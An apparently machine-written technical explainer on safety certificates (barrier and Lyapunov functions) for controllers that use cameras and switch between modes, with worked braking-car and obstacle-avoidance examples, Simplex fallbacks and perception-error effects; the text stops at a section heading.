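# Safety certificates for learned controllers that use cameras and switch between modes

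## What a safety certificate is, and what cameras and modes add

In control engineering, a safety certificate is a mathematical function used to prove something about how a machine will move, such as that a car will not hit the vehicle in front of it. The idea comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers have used for more than a century to prove that a system settles at a chosen point. In the 1940s, Nagumo worked out when a moving system can never leave a given set of states. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions* that researchers introduced the "barrier certificate" in the 2000s to verify systems that both move and switch. Engineers have since applied the modern version to cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

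The textbook proof assumes a controller that has exact values for position and speed and follows one fixed rule. Many machines now get their information from a camera, contain neural networks, and switch between modes such as cruising and braking. Each of these features weakens a different step of the proof, so we explain the proof first.

### State, controller and unsafe set

The state, written x, is the set of physical quantities that determine how the system moves next. For a car approaching a stopped vehicle on a straight road, two numbers will do: the gap d and the speed v. The dynamics are the rule f that turns the present state and an action u, such as a braking force, into the next state:

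xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

where k counts control steps. A controller is a rule that picks the action from the state. The unsafe set holds the states that the designer forbids, here every state in which the gap has fallen below zero.

A system can be outside the unsafe set now and still be certain to enter it. For example, a car doing 20 m/s one metre behind a stopped vehicle has not crashed yet, but it will. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore define a safe set as a set of states outside the unsafe set, from each of which some sequence of actions keeps the system in the safe set forever. They computed the largest such set for a model car with five state variables on a race track. The region of permitted positions shrinks inward from the track's edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

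Checking that definition directly would mean examining every possible future of the system. With a certificate, an engineer can instead check an inequality one state at a time.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h assigns a number to each state. It may be 0 or more only at safe states. And wherever h(x) ≥ 0, at least one action within the machine's limits must give

h(f(x, u)) ≥ α h(x), with 0 ≤ α < 1.

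*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition in a shorter form, h(next) ≥ α h(now).

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the system starts with h(x₀) ≥ 0 and the controller picks an action that satisfies the inequality at every step. If h(xₖ) ≥ 0, then h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ α h(xₖ) ≥ 0. Applying this repeatedly gives h(xₖ) ≥ αᵏ h(x₀). The margin may shrink at each step, but it never becomes negative, so the system never reaches the unsafe set.

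*Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) uses the same induction and adds a result for barriers whose inequality also holds where h is negative. A system that starts at h = −1 with α = 0.9 must then reach at least −0.9, then −0.81, and so on back towards the safe set. Ames and colleagues think this matters in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real machine out of the safe set even when its model stays inside.

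Notation varies between papers. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes 1 − γ in place of α, so a small γ means a slow approach to the boundary. Some papers give h the opposite sign, and flipping it gives the condition used here. In continuous time, the inequality limits how fast h may fall. If the limit is c·h per second, then over a step of T seconds h(next) ≥ e^(−cT) h(now), which is the discrete condition with α = e^(−cT).

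The discrete version constrains the state only at the ticks of the controller's clock. Wang and colleagues point out that a designer also has to consider what happens between ticks.

### Lyapunov functions, and why safety is not arrival

A Lyapunov function V measures something like distance from a goal. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and at each state some action gives

V(f(x, u)) ≤ β V(x), with 0 ≤ β < 1.

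The same induction yields V(xₖ) ≤ βᵏ V(x₀), which tends to zero. *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) presents both conditions together. The barrier function has a lower bound that decays geometrically, while the Lyapunov function has an upper bound that does. Concluding that the state itself approaches the goal also requires that V not become small far from the goal. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, ensure this by requiring V to be at least a positive constant times a power of the distance to the goal.

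Computer scientists have distinguished safety from liveness since Leslie Lamport's work on program correctness in 1977. Safety means that bad things never happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A car that stays parked forever is safe but never reaches its destination. If a car has a valid Lyapunov function for its destination, it will get there, but it may hit something on the way.

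A Lyapunov function V can be turned into a barrier function by setting h = c − V for some positive constant c. Then h(next) ≥ c − βV(now) = (1 − β)c + βh(now) ≥ βh(now), so h satisfies the barrier inequality with α = β, provided that the region where V ≤ c contains no unsafe state. Ames and colleagues advise against building barriers this way when safety is the only concern. The controller then also has to keep the system inside every smaller region V ≤ c′ that it enters, so the system could never back away slightly from the goal to go around an obstacle.

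### A car 30 metres behind a stopped vehicle

Take a car at v = 20 m/s, with d = 30 m to a stopped vehicle and brakes that can deliver a = 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m. Define

h = d − v²/(2a)

and h is 5 m: the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from this moment. With α = 0.9 the next value of h must be at least 4.5 m.

To see which actions achieve that, suppose the controller acts every tenth of a second and holds its braking b constant in between. If the car covers a distance s during the step, the gap falls by s and v² falls by 2bs, which gives

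h(next) = h(now) − s(1 − b/a).

This line proves that h is a barrier function. Full braking (b = a) leaves h unchanged, so an action that satisfies the inequality exists at every state with h ≥ 0, and h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0. The line also covers the time between clock ticks. Because s only grows during a step, h is lowest at the end of the step for any braking the car can manage, so if h ≥ 0 then, h ≥ 0 throughout the step.

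If the car holds its speed, s is 2 m and h drops to 3 m, which is too low because the inequality limits the drop to half a metre. Solving for b gives a minimum braking of about 6.0 m/s².

The choice of α sets how early the car begins to brake. With α = 0, the next h only has to be non-negative. The car can hold 20 m/s for two steps while h goes from 5 to 3 to 1. It must then brake at about 4 m/s², and after that at the full 8 m/s² until it stops touching the other car's bumper. Both settings are safe by the definition, but most passengers would prefer the one that brakes earlier.

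The gap alone, h = d, is not a barrier function because the car's brakes have limits. With α = 0.9, the inequality allows the car to hold 20 m/s at gaps of 30, 28, 26, 24, 22 and 20 m. At 18 m it requires the car to travel no more than 1.8 m in the next step, but the car travels 1.96 m even under full braking, so no available action satisfies the inequality. The crash became unavoidable when the gap fell below 25 m. If the car brakes fully from 18 m, it hits at about 10.6 m/s. Beaver (2024), in *Optimal Control Barrier Functions*, calls this the constraint compatibility problem, in which the safety condition requires more control effort than the machine can generate.

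The remedy, which goes back to early work on cruise control, is to include the braking manoeuvre in the function. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) derived its barriers from maximum braking force, including the case in which the lead car brakes as hard as it can and the follower does the same. Ames and colleagues give the general method, which is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, simulate it from the present state, and set h to the worst value that some measure of safety takes along the way. If the measure is the gap and the manoeuvre is full braking, h is d − v²/(2a).

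For this car, h rules out only states from which no manoeuvre could save it. Beaver proves a formula for the largest set from which a system with limited control can stay safe, and for this car the formula reduces to d ≥ v²/(2a), the same set that h allows. In other cases, a barrier function obtained like this can be too cautious, because a different manoeuvre might have saved the system from states that the function rules out.

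Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the other main way to compute such sets, arrives at the same place. It starts from a margin function ℓ that is negative exactly on the unsafe set and looks for a function V_s with

V_s(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V_s(f(x, u)) }.

V_s(x) is the worst margin the system will have if it acts as well as possible from x onwards. With ℓ = d, the solution is again d − v²/(2a). The standard numerical method covers the state space with a grid, so two state variables are easy to handle, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

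### The safety filter

Nothing so far says where the proposed action comes from, and that is the main practical attraction of barrier functions. The action can come from a human driver, a neural network or an old piece of cruise-control code. A safety filter takes the proposal u_prop and returns the action u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖ subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ α h(x).

The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality. If the cruise control at 30 m proposes no braking, the filter returns 6.0 m/s². If it proposes 7 m/s², the filter leaves that unchanged. The proof holds for any controller, because the induction uses only the inequality and doesn't depend on how the proposed action was produced.

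A cruder filter leaves every proposal alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then substitutes a fallback action such as full braking. Wang and colleagues describe this as the least restrictive option in principle, but it can make a machine chatter as the task controller pushes it towards the boundary and the fallback pushes it back. The smallest-change filter is smoother, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. In continuous time, if the action enters the dynamics linearly and its limits are linear, this problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time. The discrete-time version is in general nonconvex and harder to solve.

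A filter that enforces only safety can also keep the system from reaching its goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that adding a filter to a controller that reliably reaches its goal can create new resting points elsewhere, some of them stable, where the system can get stuck. In the simplest case, the car's destination lies beyond the stopped vehicle, and the filter stops the car behind that vehicle and keeps it there.

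One common design puts both certificates into a single optimisation and allows violations of the Lyapunov inequality, with a penalty, when it conflicts with the barrier inequality. This ranks safety above progress, which is surely the right order, but Dawson and colleagues observe that the controller can still deadlock when no safe direction leads closer to the goal. Escaping the deadlock usually requires a different behaviour, such as steering round the obstacle, which is one reason designers give controllers modes.

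### Modes, switching conditions and jumps

A hybrid system moves continuously within a mode and switches between modes. An engineer describes one by listing the modes and their dynamics, the conditions under which the system switches, and what happens to the state at the switch.

Now suppose the car has two modes. In cruise mode it holds its speed, and in brake mode it decelerates at 8 m/s². Cruising at 20 m/s reduces h by the full distance travelled, 2 m per step, while braking keeps h constant. Whether the car stops in time therefore depends on the switching condition. One safe condition is to switch to brake mode as soon as one more step of cruising would take h below zero. Starting from h = 5 m, the car then cruises for two steps, switches at h = 1 m, and stops 1 m short of the stopped vehicle. If it instead switches when the gap is 20 m or less, with the same modes and brakes, it hits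 the vehicle at about 9 m/s.

A stricter α moves the switch earlier. With α = 0.9 and only these two modes, cruising at 20 m/s satisfies the inequality only while h is at least 20 m, or a gap of at least 45 m. At a gap of 30 m, the car should have been in brake mode for some time.

When this car changes mode, d and v keep their values, but in other hybrid systems the state itself jumps. Ames and colleagues model a walking robot with a differential equation for the swing of the leg and a separate map, x⁺ = Δ(x⁻), for the abrupt change in state when the foot strikes the ground. Jumps can also happen on the road. If a branch falls 18 m in front of the car, the gap to the nearest obstacle drops at once from 30 m to 18 m, and h drops from 5 m to −7 m, even though the controller made no error. An inequality about ordinary steps does not cover such jumps, so the proof needs a further condition for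 them, as well as conditions on switching in general.

Engineers verify practical driving software in this form. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models a vehicle that follows waypoints as a loop that alternates between a control step and a period of continuous motion under a constant control signal. It states safety and liveness as separate properties in a logic for hybrid systems that has its own interactive theorem prover.

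### What changes when the controller has a camera

Every calculation above used d and v, but a camera supplies only an observation o, an array of pixel values. Something has to turn those pixels into an estimate of the state before anyone can evaluate h.

A small error in the speed estimate can erase the safety margin, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose the system estimates the car's speed at 20 m/s when it is really 22. The stopping distance is then 30.25 m instead of 25, so the true h is −0.25 m, while the filter still uses h = 5 m. Relying on a single camera frame makes the problem worse, because a still image shows where the other vehicle is but little about how fast the gap is closing. A proof can still hold if the error has a known maximum and the inequality is tightened to allow for it, but someone has to establish that maximum.

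Defining h on the observations themselves, without a state estimate, would require the designer to predict the next observation for each action considered, because the barrier inequality involves the next value of h. Basic physics is enough to predict the next state, but predicting the next image means predicting how every surface in view will look from a new camera position. The difficulty depends heavily on the sensor. Dawson and colleagues report that researchers could approximate a future lidar scan (a set of laser distance readings) by shifting and rotating earlier readings. For camera images they pointed to generative models, and wrote in 2022 that the errors of such models and their effect on safety still needed study.

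An image depends on the state x, but also on much else, such as the light, the weather and the colour of the other car. We can write this as o = g(x, e), where e is everything that changes the picture without changing the motion. At dusk the car still has 30 m to go at 20 m/s, needs 25 m to stop, and has h = 5 m, but almost all the pixels are different. A certificate on images therefore has to hold for every x combined with every e, rather than for every x alone, and nobody has a list of the values that e can take. Conversely, a film of water that hardly shows in the picture can lengthen the stopping distance by many metres.

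Nakamura and colleagues describe a further break with the classical setting in their work on robot arms that act directly on colour camera images. One of their tasks is to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. No short list of numbers captures the state of a soft bag, no simple equation describes how it deforms, and no obvious formula defines "spilled". An engineer could write down h for the car, but h for the bag has to be learned from data, and then someone has to check whether the learned function satisfies the inequality.

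### Proofs, tests and approvals

The word "certificate" invites two confusions.

A certificate differs from a record of passed tests because it also covers cases that nobody tested. The earlier rule that brakes at a gap of 20 m would pass a thousand tests at 15 m/s, where the car needs about 14 m to stop, but the car would crash at 20 m/s. Platzer (2012) explains in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that one bad run is good evidence that a system is unsafe, but most such systems have infinitely many states, so no finite set of tests alone can show that they are safe. The inequality for h = d − v²/(2a) covers all speeds and gaps in a few lines of algebra.

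Wang and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a function whose properties, if they hold, establish safety. They caution that the name does not imply that these properties are easy to check. A certificate is different from a regulator's approval, which is an authority's decision about a product and can rest on many kinds of evidence. Platzer suggests that a formal proof can be part of that evidence, since other people can read and check it.

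A proof is also about a model, which the real system may not match. Everything proved about the car assumed that its brakes deliver 8 m/s². If wear has reduced this to 6 m/s², the car needs just over 33 m to stop from 20 m/s but has only 30 m.

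## Certificates for controllers that switch between modes

The car in the earlier example had good brakes and two sensible modes, and whether it crashed depended only on when it switched between them. A safety proof for such a system has to cover the switches as well as the motion within each mode. Prajna and Jadbabaie showed how to do this in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), and most later work builds on their conditions.

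### One function per mode

Each mode i gets its own function hᵢ and an invariant, which is the set of states in which the machine may remain in that mode. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, restate the conditions with the opposite sign. With the sign used here, they are:

- hᵢ(x) < 0 at every unsafe state in mode i, and hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 at every state where the machine can start in mode i.
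- While mode i runs, hᵢ does not fall, whatever disturbance acts within stated limits.
- If the machine can switch from mode i in state x to mode j in state x⁺, then hⱼ(x⁺) ≥ σ hᵢ(x), where σ ≥ 0 is a constant that the designer fixes in advance for that switch.

A run starts with a non-negative value. The second condition keeps the value non-negative within a mode, and the third keeps it non-negative when the mode switches. Unsafe states have negative values, so the machine never reaches one.

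For the car, the brake-mode function is h_brake = d − v²/(2a), which stays constant under full braking. It falls by 2 m per step when the car cruises at 20 m/s, so cruise mode needs a different function. The constant h_cruise = 0 works, as long as the car never cruises in an unsafe state. When the car switches from cruise to brake mode, h_brake must be at least σ × 0 = 0. Both braking rules satisfy every condition inside the modes, but only the rule that brakes with 1 m of margin left also satisfies this switch condition. The rule that brakes only when the gap is down to 20 m violates it, because at 20 m/s the car enters brake mode with h_brake = −5 m.

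With σ = 1, the value may not drop at a switch. A smaller positive σ lets it drop but not change sign. Setting σ = 0 is stricter in another way, since the new value must be non-negative even if the old value was negative. The designer fixes σ beforehand because searching for σ and hᵢ together would involve products of unknowns, which makes the optimisation much harder. If σ is fixed and the dynamics are polynomial, standard software can search for the functions. Yang and colleagues then check the result with a separate logic solver, because numerical errors in the optimisation can produce functions that violate the inequalities.

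The third condition also covers jumps in the state. Yang and colleagues model a water tank whose pump must stop once the level passes 9, and one more unit of water pours in as it shuts down. The level stays at or below 9 while the pump runs, and water slowly leaks out after it stops. If the tank overflowed at 9.5, neither mode alone would raise the level that far, but switching the pump off could raise it to 10.

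### Two stable modes can be unstable together

Switching can also ruin convergence. The classic example comes from Branicky's *Multiple Lyapunov Functions and Other Analysis Tools for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (1998). It has two state variables, x and y, and two linear modes:

Mode A: dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −100x − y

Mode B: dx/dt = −x + 100y, dy/dt = −10x − y

In either mode alone, the state spirals clockwise into the origin. It follows ellipses that are about 3.2 times as tall as they are wide in mode A, and about 3.2 times as wide as they are tall in mode B. But if mode B runs whenever x and y have the same sign, and mode A runs otherwise, the state spirals outward. From (0, 1), mode B carries the state a quarter turn to about (3, 0) in a twentieth of a second, and mode A then carries it to about (0, −9). After one full turn, the state is about 82 times as far from the origin as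 at the start. If the switching rule is reversed, the state converges faster than in either mode alone.

Each mode has a valid Lyapunov function. V_A = 10x² + y² shrinks by a factor of e^(−2t) over t seconds in mode A, and V_B = x² + 10y² does the same in mode B. But the value of the active mode's function can jump when the controller switches modes. When mode A takes over at (3, 0), the value rises from V_B = 9 to V_A = 90, and the short quarter turn that follows reduces it by only about a tenth.

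The method of multiple Lyapunov functions allows the Lyapunov value to rise at individual switches. It compares the value of V_A each time the system enters mode A with its value at the previous entry, and does the same for V_B and mode B. If these entry values shrink by at least a fixed factor each time, the state converges.

One way to guarantee this is to require the controller to stay in each mode for a minimum dwell time τ before it switches again. In Branicky's example, a switch multiplies the value by at most 10, so τ is long enough if 10e^(−2τ) < 1, or τ > 1.15 seconds. This bound is nearly tight, because switching every 1.14 seconds with the worst timing still makes the state grow slowly. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (Poveda and Teel, 2025) also covers average dwell time, a looser rule that permits some quick switches if they are rare enough over a longer period.

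If a barrier function drops below zero at a switch, the safety proof fails immediately, even if the function recovers later. A Lyapunov value, by contrast, may rise at a switch as long as it later falls enough to make up for the increase.

### Why one continuous control law may not be enough

These dangers might lead a designer to prefer a single control law with no modes, but that may not work for reaching a goal behind an obstacle, for two reasons.

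One is the deadlock described earlier, where no safe direction leads closer to the goal. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction is touching a wide wall, with its goal directly behind the wall. It cannot move forward, and moving sideways brings it no closer. If its controller relaxes the Lyapunov inequality to stay safe, the robot stops where it is.

The robot also gets stuck in the same place if it starts a metre to the left, because sliding back towards the middle of the wall brings it closer to the goal, and the relaxed controller takes it there. With a round obstacle, the robot would slide outwards and get past unless it started exactly on the centre line. In *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees*, Matias and Silvestre (2025) show simulated robots stuck this way in front of convex obstacles, even when the barrier fits the obstacle closely.

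The other reason applies to every continuous feedback law. On a line of starting points that runs from one side of the obstacle to the other, the robot passes on the left if it starts at one end and on the right if it starts at the other. Under continuous feedback, nearby starting points lead to nearby paths, so any start close enough to one that leads left also leads left, and the same holds for the right. These two groups therefore cannot cover the whole line. There must be at least one starting point between them from which the robot goes neither way and never reaches the goal.

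The region of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system converges to the goal. By the general theorem, this region must be smoothly deformable into the whole space under continuous feedback, so it cannot have a hole left by an obstacle.

Murillo-González and Poveda (2022), in *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance*, point out that arbitrarily small position errors can hold a robot near the border, for a length of time that does not shrink as the errors do. A robot with perfect sensors would avoid this problem, because the border is infinitely thin and no real robot will start exactly on it. In some cases, well-chosen errors can make a false resting point stable. An abrupt rule such as "go left if you are left of centre" has the same weakness, since an error that changes sign from one reading to the next can keep reversing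 the decision. The controller therefore needs to store which way it chose.

### A worked remedy

Matias and Silvestre use modes to provide this memory. They enclose the obstacle in a convex polygon, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and extend each side into a straight line. The half-plane on the outer side of each line is safe and has no hole in it. The controller works in only one active half-plane at a time, with one temporary target.

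For side q, the barrier function h_q(x) is the distance from the line, positive on the outer side. The Lyapunov function is half the squared distance to the temporary target. The two inequalities can conflict only when the robot is straight out from the target, at a distance λ perpendicular to the line. There, the Lyapunov inequality requires an approach speed of at least γλ, and the barrier inequality allows at most αh_q(x). Both α and γ are rates per second. Since h_q(x) is at least λ, some action always satisfies both inequalities if α ≥ γ.

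The controller picks the next half-plane in advance and places the temporary target at least a distance μ inside it. It switches when the robot's distance into the next half-plane exceeds its distance into the current one by σ, where σ is between 0 and μ. The new barrier value is then at least σ, so the switch itself is safe.

Take a square obstacle with corners at (±1, ±1), a robot at (−4, 0) and a goal at (4, 0), all in metres, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. Left and right are equally good here, so the designer must supply a tie-break, say upwards on the page. The algorithm then gives:

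| Active half-plane | Target | Position at the next switch |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | (−1, 1.5) | (−1.2, 1.4) |
| y ≥ 1 | (1.5, 1) | (1.24, 1.04) |
| x ≥ 1 | (4, 0) | no further switch |

The robot drives up past the corner, along the top and down to the goal. With each switch, the active side faces more towards the goal side, so no half-plane can become active twice and the number of switches is finite. Matias and Silvestre use this to prove that the robot stays safe and converges to the goal from every starting point outside the polygon.

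They also compare the standard approach with a predictive controller that plans 20 steps ahead and chooses a way round by optimisation. The predictive controller avoided the deadlocks, but each calculation took about 0.2 seconds on average and a new one was needed every 0.1 seconds. The hybrid controller only has to solve a small quadratic program, whose solution has an explicit formula.

The main proof assumes exact knowledge of the state and motors strong enough to produce any velocity the conditions require. If the motors have limits, the inequalities may have no common solution at the edge of a half-plane, the same problem that ruled out h = d for the car. Matias and Silvestre tested the method in simulation, without a camera.

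LOCUS (2022), a learned controller for robots with lidar, also pairs a mode that heads for the goal with one that explores when the direct path is blocked.

### Learned functions and newer conditions

Finding a suitable function for each mode by hand is hard for systems more complicated than a car on a straight road. In *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020), Lindemann and colleagues fit these functions to recorded examples of safe behaviour. Their method requires a known model of the dynamics, both within modes and at the jumps. It imposes the barrier inequalities with a margin at the sampled states, then uses a limit on how quickly the functions can vary to cover the states in between. For example, if an inequality holds with a margin of 0.1 at a sample and its value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it also holds everywhere within 0.05 of that sample. The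 samples must also be dense enough around the switching states. Their simulations included a simple two-legged walker, whose state jumps at every footfall. The controller used the state rather than images.

In other systems, the order of the modes is unknown. The simplest approach is to find one barrier function that works in every mode, but such a function may not exist even if the system is safe. *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* (Anand, Jungers and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph to describe the options between a single shared function and one function per mode. Each node v has a function h_v, and each arrow is labeled with a mode. An arrow from v to w with mode i requires h_w(fᵢ(x)) ≥ h_v(x), where fᵢ gives the next state in mode i. The graph is path-complete if every finite sequence of modes matches some path. The inequalities along that path then prove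 safety for the sequence.

Anand and colleagues prove that a certificate needs a path-complete graph to guarantee safety. If a graph has no path for the mode sequence 1-2-1, for example, they can build an unsafe system with four positions. Mode 1 moves the state from the first position to the second and from the third to the fourth, and mode 2 moves it from the second to the third. Any other choice of mode sends the state to zero. Only 1-2-1 reaches the unsafe fourth position, and the graph has no inequality for that sequence, so all its inequalities can hold even though the system is unsafe. A certificate therefore has to cover every mode sequence that a perception error can produce, including those the designer thinks "shouldn't happen".

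In some systems, such as a power converter with a few switch settings, the controller can only choose the mode. In *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems*, Kamali, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2025) build h for such systems as the minimum of several linear expressions, so the safe set is a polyhedron with one face per expression. At a corner, where two or more expressions tie for the smallest, a single mode has to satisfy the barrier inequality for all of them. In a corner between two walls, for example, it isn't enough to have one mode that moves away from the left wall and another that moves away from the right wall.

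A search program finds the coefficients by repeatedly proposing a function, looking for a state where the conditions fail, and adding that state to the constraints on the next proposal. Kamali and colleagues then combine several such functions into one that covers a larger safe set. The resulting rule uses the full state to pick the mode that satisfies the inequalities by the largest margin. Where two modes tie, the mathematics allows any mixture of the two motions, which could mean very fast switching on a real machine.

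*Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) handles several safety limits at once and allows control at the jumps as well as between them. During continuous motion, none of the barrier functions may be decreasing at states just outside its boundary, which keeps the system from drifting out. Every jump from inside the safe set must land inside it. The paper's example is a pendulum that hits a wall and must keep its energy between two limits. A motor acts on the pendulum as it swings, and at impact the controller chooses what fraction of its speed it keeps. Suppose the potential energy at the wall is 2 joules, the lower limit on total energy is 3 joules, and the pendulum arrives with 4 joules of kinetic energy. If it keeps half its speed, it keeps a quarter of its kinetic energy and ends with exactly 3 joules in total. If it keeps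 less than half, its energy falls below the limit at impact, regardless of what the motor does afterwards.

### When a camera decides the mode

All of these proofs assume that the state estimate is correct when the controller switches. With a camera, the vision module's estimate triggers the switch, so a perception error can make the controller switch early, late or unnecessarily.

Suppose a car enters brake mode when its estimated distance to the vehicle ahead falls below 40 m and leaves it when the estimate rises above 40 m. At a true distance of 40 m, errors of a few centimetres in the estimate can make the car brake and release repeatedly. The standard fix is hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for each direction. For example, the car could brake below 40 m and release only above 45 m.

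If the true distance stays fixed and the error is at most ±2 m, all estimates lie within a range 4 m wide. That range cannot extend both below 40 m and above 45 m, so the car cannot switch modes repeatedly. With an error of ±3 m, the range is 6 m wide. At a true distance of 42.5 m, the estimate can then swing between 39.5 and 45.5 m, and the car can keep switching modes even though the distance between the vehicles is constant. In general, to prevent this, the gap between the thresholds must be at least twice the maximum error.

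Hysteresis prevents chatter, but it does not make the braking threshold safe. With an error of +2 m, the measured distance is 40 m when the true distance is 38 m, and the car may travel for another tenth of a second before the next reading. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², it can avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to about 23.9 m/s, compared with about 24.5 m/s with perfect readings. A constant error delays every stop but causes no chatter, so it may go unnoticed.

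A minimum dwell time would also stop the chatter, but the designer has to be careful where to apply it. Waiting one second before releasing the brakes makes the ride a little less comfortable, while waiting one second before applying them at 20 m/s means the vehicle travels 20 m before it starts braking. Both remedies depend on a limit such as ±2 m, which someone has to establish for the vision module and the conditions in which it will work.

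Murillo-González and Poveda built a complete controller along these lines that uses a camera to guide a vehicle round an obstacle. The vehicle moves at whatever velocity the controller commands. A convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, estimates the vehicle's position from each image. The designer knows the obstacle's position and size in advance, so the controller uses the camera only to locate the vehicle.

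The controller has two modes, each with its own region of the plane. Each region leaves out a wedge that contains the obstacle and extends to one side, so the vehicle can pass the obstacle only on the other side. Within region q, a function V_q is zero at the target, rises to infinity at the region's edge and has no other low point where the vehicle could get stuck. The vehicle moves so that V_q decreases. In the tests, the controller could switch modes once V_q reached 1.01 times the other mode's function and had to switch by the time V_q exceeded 1.1 times that function.

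With perfect position estimates, the proof is a straightforward use of multiple Lyapunov functions. V_q falls while mode q runs, and at each switch the value of the active mode's function drops by a factor of at least 1.01. The thresholds also provide a little hysteresis. After the earliest permitted switch, the ratio between the two functions needs to change by only about 2% before the controller may switch back.

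To account for the camera, Murillo-González and Poveda assume that the position error changes by at most L metres for each metre the vehicle travels. If L = 0.1 and the error is 0.2 m at a training position, the error 3 m away is at most 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 m. They also assume that suitable training data and a suitable network exist for any region and any desired error limit.

Even then, proving that small errors cause only small deviations takes some care. Poveda and Teel explain that two runs that jump at slightly different times can be far apart between the two jumps, however small the error that caused the delay. The proof therefore compares the runs as whole curves, which allows for small shifts in time.

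The resulting theorem guarantees that, for any bounded set of starting points that the controller covers and any tolerance δ, there is a perception map with which the vehicle avoids the obstacle and ends within δ of the target. No continuous controller could offer this guarantee about its structure, but it is much weaker as a guarantee about a particular vehicle. The theorem does not give the permitted error in metres, so an engineer cannot use it to tell whether a trained network is good enough. The model also treats the image as a function of position alone. This drops e from o = g(x, e), so the model leaves out conditions that make camera images difficult, such as dusk, rain and passing clouds.

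The simulated tests covered some conditions beyond the theorem. A follower robot used the network to estimate the position of a leader robot while both avoided the obstacle. The tests added noise to the robots' states, and the follower's camera failed to deliver half of its images. In another test, cloud-like patches covered parts of the images, and the controller succeeded even with a network that had not been trained on such patches. Murillo-González and Poveda show individual runs for these cases, so the failure rate over many runs is unknown.

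### Handing control to a verified fallback

A designer may also have a learned controller that performs well but that nobody can verify. The Simplex architecture pairs this advanced controller with a simpler baseline controller and requires a safety proof only for the baseline. A decision module checks the system at regular intervals and switches to the baseline while the baseline can still keep the system safe.

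Yang and colleagues define "too late" with a barrier certificate. They compute the certificate for the machine under the baseline controller and treat the states inside its boundary as recoverable. At each check, the decision module calculates every state the machine could reach before the next check under the advanced controller's present command. The advanced controller keeps control if none of these states is unsafe and every state the machine could be in at the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, the baseline takes over. By induction, the machine is in a recoverable state at every check, so the baseline can always keep it safe.

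Constructing the barrier certificate in advance takes care of the most computationally demanding step, so the decision module has to look ahead by only one interval. Without the certificate, the module would need a set of recoverable states calculated over an unlimited time horizon, and such calculations tend to become looser as they look further ahead.

In the car, the baseline could be full braking, and the recoverable states would then be those with d ≥ v²/(2a). If the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and nothing is known about its command, a car at 20 m/s may travel 2.015 m in a tenth of a second and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need 25.8 m to stop, so the module must hand over to full braking at any gap below about 27.8 m. If the distance and speed come from a camera with errors of up to ±2 m and ±1 m/s, the threshold for the estimated gap rises to about 32.5 m.

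Simplex replaces the advanced controller entirely, whereas the safety filter described earlier makes the smallest change to each action. The designer of a Simplex system therefore needs only one safe behaviour, not a safe correction for every proposed action, but the intervention is more abrupt. If the system later returns control to the advanced controller, that switch needs its own condition and some hysteresis, or the two controllers may alternate.

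The decision module needs accurate information to work, though. Yang and colleagues assume that it can sample the state and that the hardware is reliable. If the module and the advanced controller get the state from a network they share, one bad image can make the advanced controller steer the wrong way and also keep the module from intervening. Some newer designs trigger the fallback from an encoder's latents instead of an estimated state, but those latents may leave out information the module needs.

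*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety system for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the steering depends on that estimate. Cofer and colleagues added several monitors of different kinds, following an existing aviation standard for keeping complex functions within safe bounds. They generated the software for the most critical components from formal specifications. In their demonstration, the system kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective.

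The case shows how to use a vision network without proving that it is always right. But the monitors have to detect a bad estimate in time, and a certificate for the fallback does not prove that they will. If the aircraft drifts away from the centreline at 1 m/s and a monitor takes two seconds to react, it is 2 m further out when the fallback begins. The designer has to include those 2 m in the safety margin, along with the distance the aircraft needs to stop.

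## Certificates defined on sensor readings

Every certificate so far took the state as its input, so a robot had to estimate its state from sensor readings before it could evaluate h. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022) removed that step for obstacles in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*. They trained one neural network to compute a barrier function directly from a lidar scan, and another to compute a Lyapunov function from the distance and direction to the goal. Their controller, LOCUS (Learning-enabled Observation-feedback Control Using Switching), switches between heading for the goal and exploring, and needs no map of the obstacles.

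### Why use the scan and not the state

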